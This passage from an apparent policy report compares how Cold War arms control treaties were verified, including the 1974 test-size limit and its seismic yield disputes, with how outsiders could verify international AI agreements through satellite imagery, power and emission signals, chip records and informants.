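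In Syria, inspectors reached 21 of the 23 declared sites by the end of October 2013, but fighting kept them from the other two. The last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. As with the missiles in 1962, counting declared items could not show that the declaration was complete, even though inspectors now had the right to go anywhere.

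### Other reasons for the limits of the 1963 ban

If haste does not explain why the test ban left out underground tests, the best-supported alternative is that Moscow would have refused sufficient inspection however long the talks lasted. The National Reconnaissance Office paper describes the Soviet Union as "usually but not invariably" rejecting inspection before complete disarmament. That fits the test ban, SALT I and SALT II, which took very different lengths of time. Khrushchev briefly offered to allow a few visits, so the refusal was not absolute, but Moscow never offered enough to satisfy Washington.

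Moscow's acceptance of inspection did not last either. According to Chatham House, the British think tank, Russia suspended New START in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin suggested that both sides keep to the treaty's numerical limits after it expired, but his offer left out inspections and data exchanges, even though no crisis deadline forced him to omit them.

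Public alarm over fallout also favored a partial ban. Gottemoeller notes that strontium-90, a radioactive product of atmospheric tests, was getting into children's milk. Banning all but underground tests would remove most of what people feared, and the rule against debris crossing borders fits this concern. But the alarm was already strong in the late 1950s, when Moscow first turned down a ban on atmospheric tests, so it does not explain the timing. It also does little to explain the ban on tests in space, which spread much less fallout. A separate reason for that ban was that an American explosion 400 km up in July 1962 had damaged several satellites.

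Some people also wanted to keep testing. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for the 1963 treaty partly by promising an active programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Later events show this wish to keep testing more clearly. In 1974, even after seismology could meet the demands Washington had made in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit the size of underground tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing from August 1985 to February 1987, and the Reagan administration declined to join him, although Moscow was by then becoming willing to accept inspectors. Diplomats did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

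Verification had therefore become a much smaller obstacle, but no wider ban had followed. Kennedy was still seeking a comprehensive ban in June 1963, so this does not prove that weapons designers dictated the limits of that year's treaty. The dispute over inspection better explains why the comprehensive talks failed that spring. The wish to keep testing explains why so many officials were content with the partial ban and why their successors took so long to extend it.

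The missile crisis probably affected the timing of the test ban more than its contents. Khrushchev already proposed further talks on disarmament in his message of 28 October 1962, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but Kennedy kept his negotiators to the subject of Cuba until they had made progress on it. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that the test ban delegations had kept meeting even when they had no prospect of success. After the crisis, their stalled talks gave both governments something to cooperate on quickly, and the limited draft of August 1962 was ready to use.

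For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. He found that the technical work, including work on verification, usually begins years or decades before a political opening. On that view, a fast agreement is often the quick final stage of a long process, and its scope depends heavily on what governments' experts had already prepared.

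### How much six cases can show

Six agreements are too few to separate these explanations, and small changes to the list alter the result. Without the Cuban bargain, which was never a treaty, and the 1991 pledges, which nobody signed, the fast group shrinks to one agreement with inspectors and one without. Date predicts the use of inspectors a little better than speed does. None of the three agreements from before 1985 put inspectors on anyone's territory, while two of the three later ones did. But that comparison uses the same six cases, and the Syrian framework did not involve inspecting either of the states that negotiated it.

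The list also contains only agreements that governments reached. If talks about inspection collapsed for lack of time, the list would omit them and the fast agreements left on it would look narrow, which would support the argument from haste. But slow talks also collapsed over inspection. The comprehensive test ban talks did so after nearly five years, so it is hard to argue that the negotiators ran out of time.

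Crises that produced no agreement are missing as well. Sokov thinks the period soon after a serious crisis can be especially good for arms control, citing 1963 and the mid-1980s. His own account of the 1980s is less encouraging. In the autumn of 1983 Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. The Soviet Union broke off missile talks that year and did not return until 1985, and the INF Treaty came four years after the scare. Most of the experts Chatham House consulted also expect any new US–Russian arms control to come out of a crisis. Estimating how likely that is would require counting the crises after which rivals agreed on nothing.

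The evidence better fits a narrower claim. When rivals restrict their own valuable weapons soon after a crisis, they rely on verification methods they already have, can improvise or expect to have soon, and avoid opening their own territory to new inspections. This claim does not cover the 1991 pledges, because the weapons were no longer worth much to their owners, or the Syrian framework, because a third state, Syria, had to admit the inspectors.

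That leaves the 1963 test ban as the only full example and the Cuban withdrawal as a partial one, so the claim rests more on its reasoning than on the number of cases. Inspection requires procedures, trained inspectors, and a government willing to admit them. Haste makes it harder to prepare the procedures and train the inspectors, but both can be ready before a crisis, as they were for chemical weapons in 2013. More time does not make a government willing, as SALT I and SALT II showed. A fast agreement on AI could therefore include inspection if governments had prepared in advance and were willing to admit inspectors to their own sites. If they were unwilling, a slow agreement would probably leave out inspection too.

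## The 1974 limit on test size and the error in measuring it

To check the 1963 test ban, a government only had to detect an explosion and identify it as nuclear. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 allowed underground weapon tests up to 150 kilotons, so each government also had to measure the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. The conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* says that explosions of that size were easy to detect and identify, but that estimating their yield had been "remarkably contentious". Analysts could use satellites to count the silos that SALT I limited, but they had to infer the yield of a buried bomb from its tremor.

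### Why a threshold

By the spring of 1974 both governments wanted an agreement for the Moscow summit, but SALT II would not be ready. Nixon, who resigned a month after signing the treaty, also wanted to show that he still ran an active foreign policy despite the Watergate scandal, according to the National Academies.

A threshold suited the deadline because it avoided the argument over inspection quotas that had defeated the full ban in 1963. It also let the weapons laboratories and the military, who opposed a full ban, keep testing. The negotiators expected such a high limit to be easy to verify.

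The negotiators wrote the 1974 treaty in about three weeks, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant's memoir. They had the text printed on special treaty paper with a blank for the threshold, which they left for the two leaders to decide.

In a June 1974 position paper, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (DoD and AEC 1974) had instead proposed a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8 and a quota of five tests a year. The United States had also proposed a magnitude limit in 1960, to avoid arguments about how strongly different kinds of rock transmit a shock. A magnitude limit restricts the seismic signal itself, so nobody has to convert it into kilotons.

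Both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade, according to a White House release in the Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, so the limit did restrict testing. Some supporters of a full ban still thought it was too high to be meaningful. It was also to apply only from 31 March 1976, which left almost 21 months for larger tests.

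The treaty's protocol confined weapon tests to designated sites. It required each side to disclose the boundaries and geology of its sites and the yields of two calibration shots in each geologically distinct area. A calibration shot is an explosion of known yield that the other side can compare with the tremor it recorded. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes this as the first time the two countries agreed to share data on their nuclear testing.

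The promise had two weaknesses. The data were due only when the governments exchanged instruments of ratification, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other disclosed.

The negotiators foresaw some accidental breaches, because weapons designers wanted to test as close to the limit as possible and could not predict a yield exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they did not specify how large a "slight" breach could be. Either side could still ask for consultations.

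### Eighteen months for peaceful explosions

The 1974 treaty covered only weapon tests. The Soviet Union was considering nuclear explosions for large earth-moving projects, such as diverting rivers south, and a designer could have tested a weapon while claiming to dig a canal. Preventing this required careful rules, and the summit left no time to write them, so the two governments put peaceful explosions into a separate treaty.

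Those talks began on 7 October 1974 and ran for six sessions over 18 months, according to the Aerospace Corporation. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976, applied the 150-kiloton limit to each explosion but allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. If a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers with specified instruments to confirm that no single charge was over the limit. Distant seismometers would presumably have had trouble separating charges that went off almost together.

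This pair of treaties is stronger evidence that haste matters than most of the agreements compared earlier, because the same two governments dealt with the same technology within two years. The treaty they wrote in three weeks had no observers, while the one that took 18 months did. Lack of time seems to explain why the 1974 treaty left out peaceful explosions.

It explains less about why nobody was to visit the weapon test sites. The 1976 observers would have gone to civil engineering projects, where they would have seen fewer military secrets, and the 1974 negotiators thought seismology could verify the limit on test size at the weapon sites without observers.

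### From a tremor to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes the three steps analysts used to estimate the yield of a Soviet test.

They began with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the Earth's interior and reaches distant stations first. Its magnitude is

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

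where A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and B corrects for distance.

They then averaged the magnitudes from many stations, because a single reading is unreliable. Uncorrected readings of one explosion typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting for the ground under each station reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15.

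Finally, they converted the magnitude into a yield Y in kilotons, using

m = a + b log₁₀(Y), or Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield and depend on the rock. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists published values of both for the main American and Soviet test sites.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150 kt test | Yield inferred from magnitude 6.1 |
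|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 | 491 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 | 158 kt |

For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada constants give (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, which corresponds to a yield of 10^2.69, or about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk constants give (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, which corresponds to 10^2.2, or about 158 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada constants for a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have estimated its yield at more than three times the limit.

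The difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of the P wave. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the wave arrives much stronger.

Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 changes the estimate by about 36%. Ringdal (1989) cites a difference of 0.15 units between two parts of the Shagan River area, even though both are within the Semipalatinsk site. That difference amounts to a factor of nearly 1.6 in yield.

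These constants imply that a magnitude limit of 5.8 would have allowed the United States about 209 kilotons in Nevada but the Soviet Union only about 63 at Semipalatinsk. The American agencies that proposed it also insisted that any limit apply equally to both countries. They did not have these constants in 1974, so they may not have seen how large the difference was.

Seismologists are still refining the relation between magnitude and yield. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) presents a new version for part of Semipalatinsk and reports that it closely fits yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) also derives a relation from announced yields. American analysts had few such announcements in the 1980s.

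### The charge of Soviet cheating

American analysts knew that the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites differed, so they subtracted a "bias correction" from the magnitude of each Soviet explosion before applying a formula based on American tests and some French ones. The dispute was about how much to subtract. Applying different corrections to the Nevada formula shows how much the estimated yield depended on this choice.

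| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.1 | Yield inferred |
|---|---|
| None | 491 kt |
| 0.2 | 278 kt |
| 0.3 | 209 kt |
| 0.35 | 182 kt |
| 0.4 | 158 kt |

(The table is only an illustration, because the US government kept its own constants secret.)

Seismologists had to estimate the correction indirectly. They compared the magnitudes of P waves with those of surface waves from the same explosions, because surface waves largely miss the hot rock under Nevada. The comparison suggested a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two sites. Government panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the United States raised it several times in the decade before 1988. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests.

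In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. Moscow denied the charge, and some American scientists questioned it. Two months later the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established fact. The administration repeated its charge in March 1987. That August, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charge to a failure to account properly for the differences between the test sites.

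The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Statistical studies of all the Soviet explosions concluded that they were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, was one of the first groups to do such a study. It had little reason to favor a finding of Soviet compliance, since the weapons laboratories strongly opposed a full test ban.

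The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years, which suggested that the Soviet Union had at first kept to the limit and then exceeded it. But Soviet testing had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and Moscow may have moved its larger tests to the Kazakh site from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. The statistics made a programme of large violations very unlikely, though they could not rule out an occasional test slightly over the limit.

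### What a "factor of two" meant

In early 1987 a Pentagon official, Robert Barker, told two Senate committees that seismic yield estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty. He said a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons".

Cheating was risky, even though the factor-of-two uncertainty made it sound almost certain to succeed. A factor of two means that the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A 300-kiloton test therefore has less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that two such tests would both escape detection about once in 1,600 attempts.

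The second figure is too reassuring because it treats the errors as random. The office itself said that most of the uncertainty about Semipalatinsk was systematic, since nobody had calibrated the site for American analysts. If the correction was too large, it would make every Soviet test look too small, and a second violation could go undetected for the same reason as the first. To exploit this, however, the Soviet Union would have needed to know which way the Americans were wrong, which would have been hard to judge while the constants were secret. The secrecy also made it harder for Moscow to show the error in a mistaken accusation.

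Random error mainly created false alarms. If a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, a system with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with policing a 55 mph speed limit, where officers ignore a reading of 58.7 mph but not one above 65. By that standard, an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons would suggest a likely violation.

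The two governments had not agreed on such a margin. Their understanding about slight breaches covered bombs that exploded with more force than their designers intended, but did not cover errors in the other side's measurements.

The United States also tightened its standard for accuracy. In 1974 it considered measurement to within a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected that it chose this figure because a new American instrument could achieve it. Gallagher's account of verification politics would predict this kind of shift.

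The case for more accuracy was serious, however. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismology could not estimate yields accurately enough to verify compliance. Without calibration, the evidence could neither prove Reagan's charge nor completely disprove it.

### The repair

The American instrument was CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from inside the test site. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave crushes the cable, a recorder on the surface tracks how fast the cable's working length shrinks. The speed of the shock wave gives the yield, as long as the technicians know the surrounding rock and the exact distance between the holes. For a test of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in that distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

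The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons, which meant foreign staff at the test site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to use it on a few calibration shots. After that, it expected seismometers to reach the same accuracy, a factor of 1.3, without anyone staying on the site.

Moscow refused to reopen the treaty in the early 1980s but became more willing to allow access later in the decade. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a Soviet test with both CORRTEX and seismometers, in return for similar access in Nevada.

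The two governments carried out this exchange in 1988 as the Joint Verification Experiment. A paper hosted by FAS cites the experiment's Semipalatinsk test as further evidence on Soviet compliance and concludes that the accusations were based on a wrong estimate of the bias.

On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for both treaties, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The protocol to the 1974 treaty provides for on-site yield measurement with a CORRTEX-type method, and for seismic monitoring of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first. Semipalatinsk, the site that had caused the dispute, closed the following year, so the new arrangements had little time to operate there.

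The delay also had political causes. President Ford did not want a Senate debate during his 1976 election campaign, and President Carter gave priority to SALT II and a full test ban. Under Reagan, however, the United States would not ratify the treaty because its estimates of Soviet yields were too uncertain, and the data that would have improved them were due only on ratification. Both governments had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, so the United States was keeping to it even though it considered the treaty unverifiable.

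### Limits on things nobody can see directly

Any limit on a hidden quantity, such as the computation in an AI training run, raises the same problem as this treaty. The parties need to know how the quantity relates to a signal that outsiders can measure, and to agree how far over the limit a measurement must be before it counts as evidence of a breach.

The relation between seismic magnitude and yield is hard to establish from outside because the monitored state has the best data. The United States had exact yields for its own tests but very few for Soviet ones, so it started from its own data and tried to correct for the differences. A few trustworthy calibration shots would have removed most of the systematic error, but only at the calibrated sites, so confining tests to those sites was almost as important as the limit itself.

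The margin is partly a political choice. A narrow margin leads to accusations against countries that are keeping the agreement, while a wide one lets a country go somewhat over the limit. How much this matters depends on the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a test at a 100-kiloton limit could register as 50 to 200 kilotons, while a test at a one-kiloton limit could register as only 0.5 to 2 kilotons. It also advised against setting a limit just below a size at which tests become especially useful, because small breaches would then matter most.

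The office suggested starting with a limit that existing instruments could check confidently and building a better network than that limit required. The parties could then lower the limit as they learned how signals travelled through the other country's rock. The United States and the Soviet Union started with a high limit in 1974, but they put off sharing calibration data until ratification, so for years they had few of the measurements needed to lower it.

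## What can be seen of AI development from outside

A satellite can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission, just as it could photograph a missile silo in 1972. The largest data centres take around two years to build, and nobody can move them. Unlike a silo, which has one use, a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. An outside observer has to find out whether a site exists, how large it is and what it is computing, and a method that works for one of these questions may be useless for another.

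*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting data centres or training runs that break an agreement, and sorts them by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Class | Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
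| Access-dependent | The suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip manufacturers | Chips that report their location, chips that report unauthorised use |

The first class is much wider than national technical means in arms control, which include remote sensing but not whistleblowers, customs data or bank records. Energy monitoring could mean stealing a rival's grid data or placing meters on its grid. The rival would have to permit the meters or fail to notice them. A state can try all five methods without the rival's consent.

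### Photographs from above

Since November 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the size of large AI data centres based on satellite pictures, permits and other public sources. It announced the project in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A trained imagery analyst who contributed to the project then wrote FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines what satellite pictures can and cannot show.

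The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), which can cover tens or hundreds of football fields. Warehouses also have large pale roofs, so the analyst looks around the building for a substation, rows of backup generators that resemble shipping containers, and cooling equipment with fans on top. Pictures need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to show these features. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

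The first case is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, which is consistent with a satellite picture taken the day before. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but its original opening date, the third quarter of 2025, was clearly unrealistic. It later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

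The study examined a site whose location was already known. A picture from May 2024, before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and nobody could have told from it that a data centre was coming.

The second case is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which houses about 200,000 chips. The local utility had marked a planned substation on a public satellite picture as supplying 150 MW. When a second substation of about the same size appeared, the analyst inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement confirmed it. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site, when xAI had permits for 15. A satellite picture from October showed 12. FAS takes this as proof that the company had complied, which is a fair conclusion about that site on that day.

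In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, had argued that satellite pictures were of limited use because the type and number of chips and the power consumption are hard to determine from them. According to the study, no picture shows the chips, but pictures can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. Both sides are largely right, though power has proved easier to estimate than Heim and Pilz suggested, at least where analysts can combine pictures with permits and utility records.

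The study's other limits are practical. Clouds block the view, recent high-resolution pictures can cost thousands of dollars each, and a substation next to a data centre may serve a different customer. Equipment also looks different across companies and countries. Once construction ends, the view from above hardly changes, so ordinary photographs show a site's growth better than its operation.

### Heat, moving fans and exhaust

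Thermal cameras should help show whether a data centre is operating, because running chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Commercial thermal images were coarse until recently, but HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details down to 3.5 metres. FAS expects the satellite to pick up heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but did not test this in its study. A hot building could still be a factory, and thermal images can't show which program the chips are running.

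Ordinary pictures sometimes show signs of activity too. A satellite camera may record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an analysis of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, uses these smears to judge which buildings are running. In March 2026 Epoch saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building but none above those of another, which also had a crane over it. Epoch concluded that the second building was not yet at full capacity. By May that building's fans were turning and there were cars outside.

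In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), Gauld, Varon and colleagues measured exhaust instead. They studied Colossus 2, a newer data centre from the same company, now called SpaceXAI. The data centre draws power from gas turbines about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. They averaged a NASA instrument's hourly readings over two weeks at a time, rotated them to align the wind directions, and subtracted the pollution that predated the turbines.

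A plume of nitrogen oxides appeared in December 2025, with emissions of 530 ± 220 kg an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour. Emissions rose later than the number of turbines on site, which suggests that the company was not running all of them.

The signal was strong because most of the turbines had no equipment for removing nitrogen oxides. The company's permit covers 41 cleaner turbines, which together would emit about 47 kg an hour, too little for this method to detect. Exhaust is therefore a poor measure of electricity unless the observer knows how clean the turbines are.

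The team also needed American records to interpret the readings. Its estimates for seven US power plants were too low by a factor of about 1.8 compared with their metered emissions, so it corrected for that. Another gas plant is too close to Southaven for the instrument to have separated the two, but that plant's metered emissions showed that it was not the source. Other satellites could make similar measurements worldwide, but if a country kept its emissions records secret, an analyst would find it much harder to correct the estimates and rule out nearby sources. American seismologists had the same difficulty with Soviet test sites.

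### Electricity supply

Electricity consumption is probably the best outside guide to how much computing a site could be doing. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate energy figure could give an approximate number of operations, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. They cite economists who questioned China's reported growth because it didn't match the country's energy consumption, a comparison that was possible because the energy figures were available.

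A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop, so a steady load narrows the search. It doesn't identify what is using the power, because other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have steady loads, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

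Figures for a site's power use are also hard to get, since the utility's records are in the suspected state, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 MW and think a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly.

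### Chips, components and payments

Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity exists from chip sales, even without knowing where the chips are. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total above 15 million, using financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

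Customs records could show where some of these chips went. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases. Smugglers and shell companies can evade both checks, and neither covers chips a country makes for itself.

China's domestic production of AI chips matters more every year, so analysts estimate it from the supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output of Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis is a commercial firm, and outsiders cannot easily check its numbers.

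Another approach is to find the scarcest component. Modern AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China could supply domestically in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Even without photographs, an estimate like this can put an upper bound on how much a country could be hiding, though it depends on a forecast of Chinese memory production.

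### Intercepts and informants

A government could answer all three questions at once by intercepting messages between a developer, its data centres and its chip suppliers. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use signals intelligence and name such messages as likely targets. How well it works against AI projects is secret. A government that learned of a hidden training run this way might also be reluctant to publish its proof, because that could reveal what it can intercept.

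*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite pictures are treated as a less robust supplement. This makes sense because the aim is to verify what models, data and code a developer has used, which an engineer can know but a photograph cannot show.

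But informants are unpredictable. Baker and colleagues write that a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Money can weaken that loyalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016 later received $83 million between them. But that programme operates under American law. An engineer in a country that treats such reports as treason would risk much more than a job, and a foreign government could do little to protect them.

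### Testing released models

Once a company releases a model, a foreign government can test it like any other customer, for example to measure how well it writes code or to see whether it will help with a cyberattack. These tests come after training has finished, and they miss any model the developer has not released.

Tests of a model's capabilities are weak evidence of the size of its training run. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a strong model may have come from a fairly small run. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, a tester can count them and better estimate the run's size, but would still need to know how much data the developer used.

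### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Outside observers are good at detecting large data centres whose owners are not hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this changes as sites get smaller.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Little else, on so small a building |
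| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost any commercial building |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10 MW and above are mostly detectable. Their evidence is a test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

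FAS is more pessimistic in its study. It doubts that analysts can find even hyperscale data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic, and it calls automated detection mostly conceptual currently.

The disagreement is partly about the task, since recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A program that checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, much as test ban inspectors would have had to investigate earthquakes.

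In practice, analysts start with a clue to a data center's location. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to confirm buildings at addresses taken from commercial records, and warns that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that began with only a report that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's analysts looked through the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found other companies' sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

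Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 30% and 79%. The database grew from just over a dozen sites in late 2025 to 99 about a year later, so the limit so far has probably been staff time, and the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden. Epoch also gives priority to large sites and says that many sites of less than 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing.

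The database covers China less thoroughly. Most of its sites are American, partly because local governments in the United States publish permits. Chinese substations are often inside ordinary-looking buildings, which hides one of the features analysts rely on. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and hyperscale data centres in 2023. Many of them presumably run ordinary software, so an analyst would have to work out which ones hold AI chips.

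Deliberate hiding makes this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. Nobody has tested this publicly. A government could disguise a site as another energy-intensive industry or spread the chips over several smaller sites.

Chip records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Epoch had counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of the others could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten 100,000-chip sites. Knowing that Google owns a chip also does not show which building it is in.

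### Estimating its size

Size is harder than existence, but analysts can often get within a factor of two. Epoch AI works mainly from the cooling equipment:

1. Analysts count the cooling units in pictures with a resolution of 30 cm or better, and measure or count their fans.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
3. They divide the total by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power, the electricity available to the computers alone.
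4. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it, to get the number of chips. If they do not know which chips are inside, they assume the types the owner was acquiring at about that time.

A Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which led to an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling for the site. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

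Most estimates are less exact. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch had used some of the same data to adjust its model, so this range probably understates the error. Epoch's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

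The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outside fans, although a single centre can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15,700 MW. The largest, Colossus 2, has 1,246 MW. These numbers go out of date quickly. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI data centers*, so a picture a few months old may miss a whole building.

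The last step, converting power to computing capacity, can add a much larger error. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Its figures for Colossus 2 imply about 1,180 per megawatt, because SpaceXAI has more efficient chips. An analyst who assumed Horinger had chips like those at Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's figure. Heim and Pilz's objection about chip type therefore matters most at this step.

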